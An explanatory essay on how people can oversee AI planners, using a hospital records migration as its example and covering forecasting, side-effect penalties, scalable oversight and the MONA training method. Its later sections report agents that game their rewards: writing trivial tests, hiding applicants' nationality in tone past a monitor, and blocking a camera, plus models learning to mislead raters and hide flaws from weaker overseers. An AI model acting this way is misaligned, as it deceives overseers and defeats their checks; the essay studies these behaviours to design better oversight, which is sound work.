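The agent scored highest on safety when every forecast was reversed, because it got almost nothing done and so broke few rules. The compulsory check raised safety for all four agents on these tasks but used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks in a simulated home, the check raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four.

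The most surprising result is in the last row, where true results helped no more than predicted ones. Each test covered a single action, and the agent could still choose an unsafe one later. An open agency can do better because the whole plan exists in advance, so engineers can rehearse all twelve steps in order. The managers also decide what to do about a forecast, whereas the four agents asked for optional forecasts in fewer than half of the digital tasks. But poor forecasting beyond the next step hurts an open agency more, because the managers approve twelve steps at once.

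### What small errors add up to

Suppose the evaluators forecast each of the twelve steps correctly 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole forecast is right is then

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78,

so more than one plan in five contains a surprise. To be right about the whole plan 95% of the time, they would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

But mistakes are rarely independent. If all twelve forecasts depend on the same belief, they are right or wrong together, and the whole forecast is right 98% of the time. If two mistakes never occur in the same plan, it is right 1 − 12 × 0.02 = 76% of the time. Independence therefore gives nearly the lowest chance of a flawless forecast. Shared mistakes make a flawless forecast more likely but a failure much worse. Three or more steps go wrong in about one plan in 650 when mistakes are independent, whereas all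 twelve go wrong in one plan in 50 when every forecast depends on the same belief.

A wrong forecast can also make later ones less reliable, because the later steps start from a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose each forecast is 98% reliable until the first mistake and 50% reliable afterwards. The chance of getting every forecast right is still 78%, but plans with at least one wrong forecast now average nearly four, instead of about one. Checkpoints limit this damage, since the evaluators can forecast the remaining steps again from what has happened.

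Dependence matters most for the deadline. Suppose eight steps each copy a ward in about three hours, with a standard deviation σ of one hour, and the other four steps take exactly 16 hours in all. The plan should finish in 40 hours, with eight to spare. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two copying times, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*), with *n* = 8.

With *ρ* = 0, the standard deviation of the total is 2.8 hours, and if the total follows a normal distribution, the hospital misses its deadline about 0.2% of the time. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 6 hours and the chance of missing the deadline is 9%. If a slow network delays every copy equally (*ρ* = 1), the standard deviation is 8 hours and the chance is 16%. The estimate for each ward is the same in all three cases, so the managers can't see the difference by reading the plan step by step.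 Copying one ward as a rehearsal would show them how fast the network is and improve all eight estimates. They could also ask how the plan would do under the worst of many plausible world models, instead of the most likely one.

### Estimating the probability of named outcomes

A forecaster can put a probability on a whole outcome without forecasting every step separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After about five minutes of research, it put the probability at 7%, mainly because several unlikely things would all have to happen. Nobody can check that forecast until 2040, but AI forecasters now have a record on questions that resolve sooner.

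ForecastBench, the main benchmark for forecasting, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases of things like share prices. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute published the main result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

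AI forecasting has improved quickly. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

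Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. But the forecaster now thinks AI agents are close to human performance, after denying it a year earlier.

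A more important doubt for an open agency is whether this skill extends to a private plan. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters as of 11 August and found that none had beaten that price after accounting for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters. Forecasters would have no such price for the hospital's records, because nobody runs a betting market on them.

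A plan also raises conditional questions, such as how likely an outage is if the managers choose the one-night plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement, and thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on such questions.

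Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose hospitals tend to switch to a new system in one night when their old one is already failing, so that 80 of 100 hospitals that switched in one night had failing systems, compared with 20 of 100 that switched gradually. If outages hit 35% of hospitals with failing systems and 10% of the others, whichever plan they chose, then 30 of the one-night hospitals and 15 of the gradual ones had an outage. A forecaster who gives those figures is correct, but a manager who picks the gradual plan because of them does not lower the hospital's risk of an outage.

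The managers need a causal forecast, which estimates the effect of changing only the plan. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can make such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The hospital can do something similar by rehearsing each plan on an identical copy of its database.

Commercial forecasting mostly concerns questions other than the consequences of a plan. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the company Mantic gives a large American firm scenarios for how regulation in its sector might develop. The firm doesn't control that regulation, so the forecast doesn't depend on which plan the firm picks.

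### Effects that nobody named

Evaluators can only put probabilities on outcomes they have thought of, so they may miss side effects, which are changes that a plan causes but its goal does not require. For example, switching off an old database might stop a pharmacy's monthly stock report, which nobody mentioned to the proposers.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), tries to limit side effects without a list of them. It gives an agent some extra goals besides its main one and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the reward the agent could expect to collect for extra goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let *a*₀ be doing nothing. The penalty is

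Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|,

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward *R* minus a scaled version of the penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

The scale can be the sum of the values for doing nothing, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent can either delete the old database or archive it.

| | Do nothing | Delete | Archive |
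|---|---|---|---|
| Recover an altered record | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Produce the pharmacy report | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Run new software on the server | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The scale is 20. With *λ* = 2, deleting scores 10 − 2 × 23/20 = 7.7 and archiving scores 8.9, so the agent archives the database. With *λ* = 0.5, deleting scores about 9.4 and archiving about 9.0, so the agent deletes it.

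In the simple test environments of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents with this penalty still earned their main reward and avoided side effects, even when the researchers picked the extra goals at random. In a real hospital, the penalty has several weaknesses. It counts improvements as well as losses, so 8 of the 23 points for deleting the database come from freeing the server. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), penalising changes in both directions removes an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities, but it also discourages useful changes. Doing nothing is a poor baseline if the old server is about to fail, because rescuing the records would then count as a large change. The penalty also measures only what the agent itself could do, so it can miss harm to a patient, and an agent could avoid the penalty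 by setting up another system to act in its place.

Someone also has to choose *λ*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to adjust it as results come in, with a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This would help a company that approves thousands of similar steps more than a hospital that moves its records once. The hospital would also have to estimate every *Q* value by forecasting what staff could still do after each step. An evaluator could still use the idea informally by listing what the hospital can do today and asking which of those things each step would make harder.

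### The record of environmental impact statements

In many countries, a company that wants to build a mine or a dam must first publish an environmental impact statement, which predicts what the project will do to water, air and wildlife. Officials then decide whether to approve the project. The company usually pays for the statement, so it resembles a proposer forecasting the results of its own plan.

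Few researchers have checked the predictions in environmental impact statements against what happened. Before the first national audit, in Australia in the early 1990s, audits had covered only 4 statements in Britain and 29 in the United States. The Australian auditors found many statements too vague to test and kept only the predictions that gave a measurable quantity. The average accuracy of these was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure is an average of how close the predictions came, not the share that were correct. The audit is decades old, and today's methods may be more accurate.

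The hospital can at least require predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "no more than 40 of the 40,000 records will fail the comparison at hour 20" rather than "disruption to clinics will be minimal". If each proposer has to attach a few such predictions, and somebody other than the proposer measures the results, the managers will have a record of a system's accuracy to consult the next time it gives them a forecast.

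## Can people judge plans made by a planner better than they are?

A record of past forecasts helps the hospital's managers decide how far to trust a proposer, but they still have to judge each plan. So far, a careful reader could understand the flaws, such as deleting the old database before comparing the records. Drexler expects the arrangement to keep working when the proposers know far more than the managers about databases, and perhaps about running hospitals too.

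### Why judging may be enough

For people, as for a plan validator, checking a plan is often easier than finding one. A manager who could not write a timetable for moving eight wards can still notice when one sends the same technician to two wards at the same hour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training AI agents on an overseer's approval, relies on plans being easier in practice to evaluate than to write and carry out. The overseer only has to predict how useful a step will be and does not need to be able to complete the plan.

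Critics reduce the work further by showing managers where to look. If the critics are as capable as the proposers, people might be able to oversee planners that are much more capable than they are, as a judge with no engineering training can decide a case about a collapsed bridge after hearing experts from both sides.

### Why it may not be

People who lack the planner's knowledge can't see some of the flaws in its plans. Suppose the old system stores thyroid doses in micrograms and the new one reads every dose as milligrams. The step "copy the medicines table" would then multiply those doses by a thousand, and the plan's wording would not show the error. If a critic spots the problem, a pharmacist can confirm it by checking one record.

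Judging a plan is harder when the planner's advice rests on no single fact. A proposer might recommend moving intensive care first, against every manager's instinct, because of faint patterns across thousands of earlier migrations. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The rules of Go settle who won, but a hospital has no such rules, so a strange step might be brilliant, or it might be bad in a way the judges can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't be relied on to tell the difference.

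Managers also favour plans whose value they have overestimated, because they choose the plan that looks best to them. This problem doesn't depend on any particular flaw.

### What happens when people pick the best-looking plan

Suppose each plan has a true value *V*, and the managers see an apparent value

*A* = *V* + *X*,

where *X* is the error in their judgement. Let *V* and *X* be independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and use that standard deviation as the unit. If *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of *n* plans appears to beat the average plan by √2 · *m*ₙ. Since *V* and *X* vary equally, half of this lead is real on average and half is error.

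| Plans compared | Apparent lead over the average plan | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If one unit is worth ten hours of disruption, managers who choose among four plans expect to save about 15 hours compared with the average plan, and actually save about 7. With 1,000 plans, they expect to save 46 hours and actually save 23, so both their disappointment and the benefit to the hospital are larger.

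The results are worse when the planner is far ahead of its judges, because the judges make larger errors. If *X* has three times the standard deviation of *V*, only a tenth of a plan's apparent lead is real. The plan that looks best out of four is then 0.3 better than average, but the judges overrate it by 2.9. Even with 1,000 plans to choose from, these judges gain only 1.0, not much more than better judges gain from four.

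The benefit can also disappear altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If *X* is independent of *V* and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞.

In words, plans with extremely high scores are on average no better than plans picked at random. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If the error has a very light tail, as in a normal distribution, and plans can be arbitrarily good, the expected true value instead grows without limit as the score threshold rises.

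A plan can get a very high score because it is excellent or because the managers greatly overrate it. If such large errors are more common than excellent plans, a very high score is probably due to an error. Suppose that one plan in 100 cites a past success that never happened, which makes it look ten units better than it is. Among four plans, there is a 4% chance that at least one does this. Among 1,000, about ten will, and the managers will almost certainly choose one of them. If the false claims also vary widely in how much they inflate a plan's score, the managers will choose the plan with the most inflated score, and its true value will be close to average.

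Researchers don't know whether real judges make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found only small gains. These models are small and old, and nobody has run a similar test on people who judge plans.

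A light tail isn't enough if the judge's errors depend on a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues assume that the two are independent, but they think real reward models probably violate this assumption. They describe a case in which the judge knows the exact value of very good and very bad plans but makes normally distributed errors about those in between. If those errors are large enough, almost all the highest scores go to ordinary plans.

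They also point out that capping scores prevents the worst outcome. The managers could score each plan from one to five, treat all the fives as equal, and rehearse those on a copy of the database. A plan with a false claim would still get a five, but a bolder claim would not raise its score.

### How people judged an agent's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave people a task much like the managers' task, though with lower stakes. They recruited 347 people online and kept 248 after attention checks and other exclusions. Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action in a simulation.

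The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, and the other half had to use it as it was. In each half, some participants supervised the execution and could approve, comment on or replace each action, while the agent ran the plan alone for the others. The table gives each group's size and the share of tasks that ended correctly.

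| | Agent executes alone | Participant supervises each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stays as written | 63 people, 54% | 64 people, 53% |
| Participant may edit the plan | 61 people, 47% | 60 people, 56% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

He and his co-authors chose the tasks so that three had flawed plans, and these were also the three that people considered risky. The currency plan put two transactions into one main step, so the agent made only the first. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions.

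The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called this trust "calibrated" if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated 50% of the time. The rate was 75% to 97% for the three correct plans, depending on the task and the group, and 3% to 27% for the three flawed plans.

A person who trusted every plan would also have averaged 50%, because half of the plans were flawed. The participants who couldn't edit nearly did this. Averaged over tasks and groups, they trusted both the correct plans and the flawed plans 87% of the time, so their approval was almost no help in telling which plans were good.

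Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.8 for unedited plans and 3.6 or 3.7 for edited ones. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.35, because some people noticed the double step and split it, but it made all three correct plans worse. Participants who could edit also found the work more demanding and had less confidence in the plan.

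Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The agent got 6% of these trips right when it ran the original plan alone, and 23% when a participant supervised. So it was easier to catch a wrong choice as the agent made it, but most supervised trips still went wrong.

The study's use of GPT-3.5-turbo limits how far its results apply to current systems. A newer model would probably avoid these flaws, and any that remained would be rarer and perhaps harder to notice. The participants earned only about £8 an hour, plus 5p for each good plan or correct result, and learned the rule of one action per step from a short tutorial. Hospital managers have much more reason to be careful, though tired or hurried ones may approve plans without really reading them.

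The measure of trust is also somewhat harsh. The agent, working alone from the flawed credit card plan, still finished the task correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan were often right about the result. But the currency plan failed every time in the groups that couldn't edit it, and 80% to 89% of those participants still trusted it.

The planner in this study was not better than its judges. Somebody who had followed the tutorial and read the task closely could have found the flaws without any expertise in banking or repairs. The study therefore can't show how well people would judge a superior planner's plans, but it does show that when a plan looks orderly and complete, people may miss flaws they are capable of seeing. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled the participants in this way.

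People did better on a task where they could check every step against simple rules. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Half of the plans attributed to the language model GPT-4o were wrong, and participants correctly judged 76% of the ones they saw. With written explanations they correctly judged 88%, but the explanations had already told them whether the plan was right, so this result shows little about whether explanations help people find mistakes. When participants could ask GPT-4o to revise a plan, they correctly judged 69% and said they trusted the planner slightly more. Neither change was statistically significant, and with two plans per person in each condition, the study could detect only large effects.

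### Weaker judges and stronger models

Scalable oversight is the general problem of using weaker judges to supervise stronger AI systems. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges, which let them test many more cases. Each judge chose between two answers to a question. In one arrangement, consultancy, a single strong model argued for an answer and the judge could question the model. In another, debate, two strong models argued for opposite answers.

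The judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues say this is a weak comparison, because such a consultant is bound to mislead. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is more informative. Debate helped when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, though a judge who could read the article did better still. On questions of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

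Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what a proposer does. Judges who heard one consultant were equally convinced whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who heard a debate were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, and that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many of the mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Hospital managers at the approval gate are in the same position when they read one plan with its proposer's justification. Having four proposers doesn't change this unless somebody also argues against each plan, so the critic helps the managers more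 than the three extra plans do.

The critic also has to be strong. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, because a strong model defending the wrong answer faced an equally strong opponent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled oversight without this balance as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player who is 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap in general ability, using chains in which each model oversees a stronger one.

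| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, where one side hides a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. In these games the stronger system tries to defeat its overseer, so the figures don't apply to an honest proposer that makes mistakes. Backdoor Code is probably the most relevant game for the hospital, because a proposer with aims of its own could hide a flaw in a migration script in the same way.

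Training a planner on its judges' approval can lead it to mislead them, even if it isn't hostile. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, found that training on human ratings made a model's wrong answers more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasiveness helps a critic who has found a real flaw as much as it helps a proposer who is hiding one, but when both are this persuasive, managers can't treat feeling convinced as evidence.

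### Training a planner on approved steps

Choosing among four plans is a mild form of selection. Training a proposer on the managers' choices is a much stronger one, because each choice changes the model a little and training may run for many thousands of rounds. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards an agent for good results and the agent learns to earn more reward. If the reward doesn't match what people want, the agent may learn to earn it in ways they would reject, which is called reward hacking.

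Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent writes the test for comparing old and new records at step four and copies the records at step five. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent at step five if the copied records pass, so it gains by writing an easy test at step four. Each step looks harmless alone, and the overseer may never notice how they fit together.

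If *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i* and the task has *T* steps, ordinary training teaches the agent to choose step *i* so as to increase

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T.

The new method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces all the later rewards with one number, *A*ᵢ:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

Here *A*ᵢ is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Passing the test later earns nothing for the step that wrote it, so the agent has no reason to write an easy test and instead writes the one the overseer thinks is most useful. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

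Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. Two of these used language models based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and there both methods used the same rewards.

| Task | What the agent learned from ordinary training | What it learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but trivial tests, and poor code that passed them | To write code that did better on separate, high-quality tests, although its measured reward was lower |
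| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text | To hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, which a monitor missed | To decide without it, about as well as the remaining information allowed |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A Welsh applicant and an English applicant had the same income (about $61,500) and expenses (about $61,100). The rewritten text described the Welsh applicant's finances as healthy and the English applicant's as precarious, without mentioning either nationality.

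The original MONA results appear mostly as graphs, but Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted figures from the released data for a version of the box task with a neural network. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it cheated in none and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

In that comparison, MONA had a perfect approver, which no hospital has. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. His runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so we can't tell from them whether MONA works with an imperfect approver. Farquhar and colleagues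 instead added random errors to the perfect approver, and the agent could still do the box task well without cheating if they let it look a few steps ahead.

Approval has to be given before the result is known. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval. The hidden signalling returned, because the agent learned to write in a tone that led the copy to use the applicant's nationality. MONA is therefore in some tension with the earlier advice to rehearse plans on a copy of the database. The managers can safely use a rehearsal to decide whether to run a plan, but if a developer then trains the proposer on rehearsal results, most of MONA's protection disappears.

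MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, since an agent trained this way still benefits from making the overseer think well of its current step. This is a large gap for an open agency, because a proposer may write all twelve steps of the migration at once, and MONA would treat the whole plan as a single step. It would remove the proposer's incentive to put something in one plan that makes a later one easier to approve, but not its incentive to write a plan that merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which is another argument for approving the migration ward by ward.

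An agent that learns only what its overseer already finds sensible won't discover strategies as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents will earn less reward than others almost by definition, so they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for agents whose strategies people can no longer assess. MONA also removes only the incentives that come from this training, so a model that had picked up harmful aims elsewhere could still act on them.

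### Which plans people can judge

People judge plans best when an objection is much easier to confirm than to find. This is true of the order of the steps, the total cost and the microgram error, because a critic can point to the problem and a manager or pharmacist can check it. In such cases, people can still judge the plans of a far more capable planner, provided that the critics are about as capable as the planner and have a reason to object. People should ask for these objections even when a plan looks complete, since the participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones.

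Other plans depend on things like copying times, and there is no evidence about these until somebody does part of the work. The managers can approve the work at one clinic, measure what happens and then decide about the next. Someone other than the executor should define the measurements, because the MONA experiments show that an agent that helps set its own test can learn to make the test easy.

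Neither approach helps when a step can't be undone and only the planner can judge its merits. The planner might recommend that the hospital wipe the old database on the first night, for reasons that no critic can reduce to something a manager could check, or sign a ten-year contract whose effects will appear long after the decision. If the managers approve because the planner is usually right, the gate adds very little. They can instead reject the step and accept a plan that they understand but that may be worse. Sometimes they can also change the step so that its results arrive while there is still time to act on them, as they did when they kept the old database for a month.

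## Can a formal model and a proof replace human judgement of the plan?

If the hospital's managers had a proof that wiping the old database on the first night keeps patients safe, they could approve the step without understanding why the planner chose it. David Dalrymple designed his Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, around this possibility. In his design, people judge a mathematical model of the world and a specification instead of the plan itself. A program then checks whether the plan would meet the specification if the model is right.

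Dalrymple thinks people can understand a model of the world much better than the plans an AI system makes with it. The rules of Go are simple, for example, but the best strategies are beyond every human player. So he wants everything an AI system learns to pass through a model that people understand before it has any large effect on the world, and he would throw away whatever doesn't fit into the model.

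He wanted a system that could end the period in which a badly designed AI might cause a global catastrophe, without causing one itself. The hospital database is a much smaller case, which makes it easier to show how the parts fit together.

### The parts of the architecture

The architecture produces a policy, which gives an action for every situation, whereas a plan only lists steps. A policy for the migration might be "copy the next ward if fewer than ten records fail the comparison, and otherwise stop and call an engineer".

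| Part | What it does | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Helps representatives agree on what is open to negotiation | The order of the move is open; closing the emergency department is not |
| Modellers | AI systems write predictive models, which people review piece by piece | A model of copying times, network faults and overnight lookups |
| Version control for models | Records each change, who has reviewed it and where reviewers disagree | The pharmacist has approved the allergy part; two engineers disagree about the network |
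| Elicitors | AI systems help people express their wishes in the model's terms | "Doctors can look up allergies" becomes a condition on every lookup |
| Version control for preferences | Does the same for wishes, and updates them when the model changes | The model gains a notes field, so staff rewrite the allergy condition to include it |
| Policy search | Trains policies inside the model, for different weightings of the wishes | Some policies are faster and some disturb the wards less |
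| Verified simulator | Looks for the worst ways each policy could go wrong | It finds a night when the network slows during a copy |
| Bargaining solver | Picks a compromise between stakeholders | Wards and clinics want different policies |
| Stakeholder review | People compare the proposed policy with carrying on as before, and vote | Staff representatives accept the policy or send it back |
| Time-bounded deployment | A top-level policy runs until a set date and gives detailed work to narrow, short-lived policies | The top-level policy expires after 48 hours |

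AI systems also look for flaws in the model and the wishes that people and AI systems write. Some modellers produce sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. Some elicitors produce sequences that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate. For example, if the hospital's condition is that every allergy lookup returns within ten seconds, an elicitor might describe a night on which every lookup returns in one second with a blank field. The staff would then see that their condition must also cover what the lookup returns.

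The verified simulator uses a method called branch and bound. Suppose the hospital requires that no more than 40 of its 40,000 records are ever unreadable at once. The simulator treats all the nights that the model allows as one group and calculates an upper bound on how many records could be unreadable at once on any of those nights. If the bound is 300, the simulator splits the group, perhaps by network speed, and calculates a bound for each part. It splits only groups whose bound is above 40, and it stops when none is left or when it finds a night that breaks the rule. An AI system can suggest where to split, and a bad suggestion wastes time but can't get an unsafe policy accepted.

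### Four hypotheses

The design depends on four hypotheses, which Kolly and Segerie restated in plainer language in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) after discussing the plan with Dalrymple.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build a model that is accurate enough for the job and that they collectively understand, as scientists understand existing science. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that building the model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

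The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that meeting a list of human-readable conditions is enough to rule out disaster, and that some policy can meet them all. Dalrymple's example is that you don't need to understand music to know that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels. For his larger project, he hopes to base the conditions on boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. A rule against crossing boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which grows inside the body.

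The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is the claim that software will be able to prove limits on what a trained policy does, and soon enough to matter. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. In 2023, though, model checking for agents that act over time still worked only in simple environments.

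The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis holds that developers can train a policy to pursue results only up to a deadline, for example by making its reward negative afterwards. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this as a shutdown timer, which is easier to build than a shutdown button. Dalrymple suggested a limit of decades for the top-level policy. That seems a long time to rely on a list of conditions that may be incomplete.

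Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis is false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because nobody deploys the policy if the software can't find a proof. It is less convincing for the model and the list of conditions, because people can't tell from a correct proof whether the model is accurate.

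### Safety under every model in the set

Nobody has a perfect model, so Dalrymple's design uses many at once. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, and it lets engineers separate the odds they know from the odds they don't. A policy passes only if its chance of harm is below the limit under every distribution in the set *C*:

max *P*(harm) < limit, over all *P* in *C*.

Suppose the hospital accepts at most a 1% chance that doctors will be unable to see patients' allergies for more than ten minutes. The risk depends on whether the network is slow that night. The engineers' best guess is a 20% chance of a slow network, but they can't rule out anything between 10% and 30%.

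| Policy | Harm if fast | Harm if slow | At the best guess | Worst case in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the old system off during the copy | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.96% | 1.34% |
| Keep the old system readable | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.92% | 0.93% |

Both policies pass at the best guess, but only the second passes in the worst case, where the first has a risk of 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.34%. The rule therefore favours policies whose safety doesn't depend on things the engineers are unsure about. The risk changes linearly with the probability of a slow network, so the checker only has to look at the two ends of the range.

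The result also depends on how wide the set is. If the engineers allow any chance of a slow network from 0 to 100%, the worst-case risk is 4% for the first policy and exactly 1% for the second, and neither passes. If they allow only 10% to 20%, the first policy passes with a worst case of 0.96%. But if the real chance is 30%, the hospital runs a 1.34% risk under that policy, even though the proof is correct.

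One commenter under Dalrymple's post thought that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the set of models. The set has to be wide enough that any harmful trick shows up in at least one model, but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter thought that if such a set is possible, a small working example should exist, and reported that Dalrymple seemed to agree and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

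### Choosing between policies that suit different people

Several policies may pass the safety check, and they may benefit different people. Suppose three pass, and the wards and the clinics each score how much better off they would be under each policy than with no migration at all. The bargaining solver can use the mathematician John Nash's method, which multiplies the two gains for each policy and picks the policy with the highest product.

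| Policy | Wards' gain | Clinics' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Nash's method picks the second policy, but a lottery does slightly better. If the solver chooses the second policy with probability *q* and the third otherwise, the expected gains are 2 + 2*q* for the wards and 5 − 2*q* for the clinics. Their product is

(2 + 2*q*)(5 − 2*q*) = 10 + 6*q* − 4*q*²,

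which is highest at *q* = 0.75. Each side then expects a gain of 3.5, and the product is 12.25. This is why the architecture includes randomisation. Dalrymple would take the random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify, so that nobody can rig the draw.

Another lottery, with a 37.5% chance of the first policy and a 62.5% chance of the third, also gives each side an expected gain of 3.5, but one side is sure to do badly. In this case I would expect a hospital to choose the second policy without a draw, because the improvement from 12 to 12.25 is tiny.

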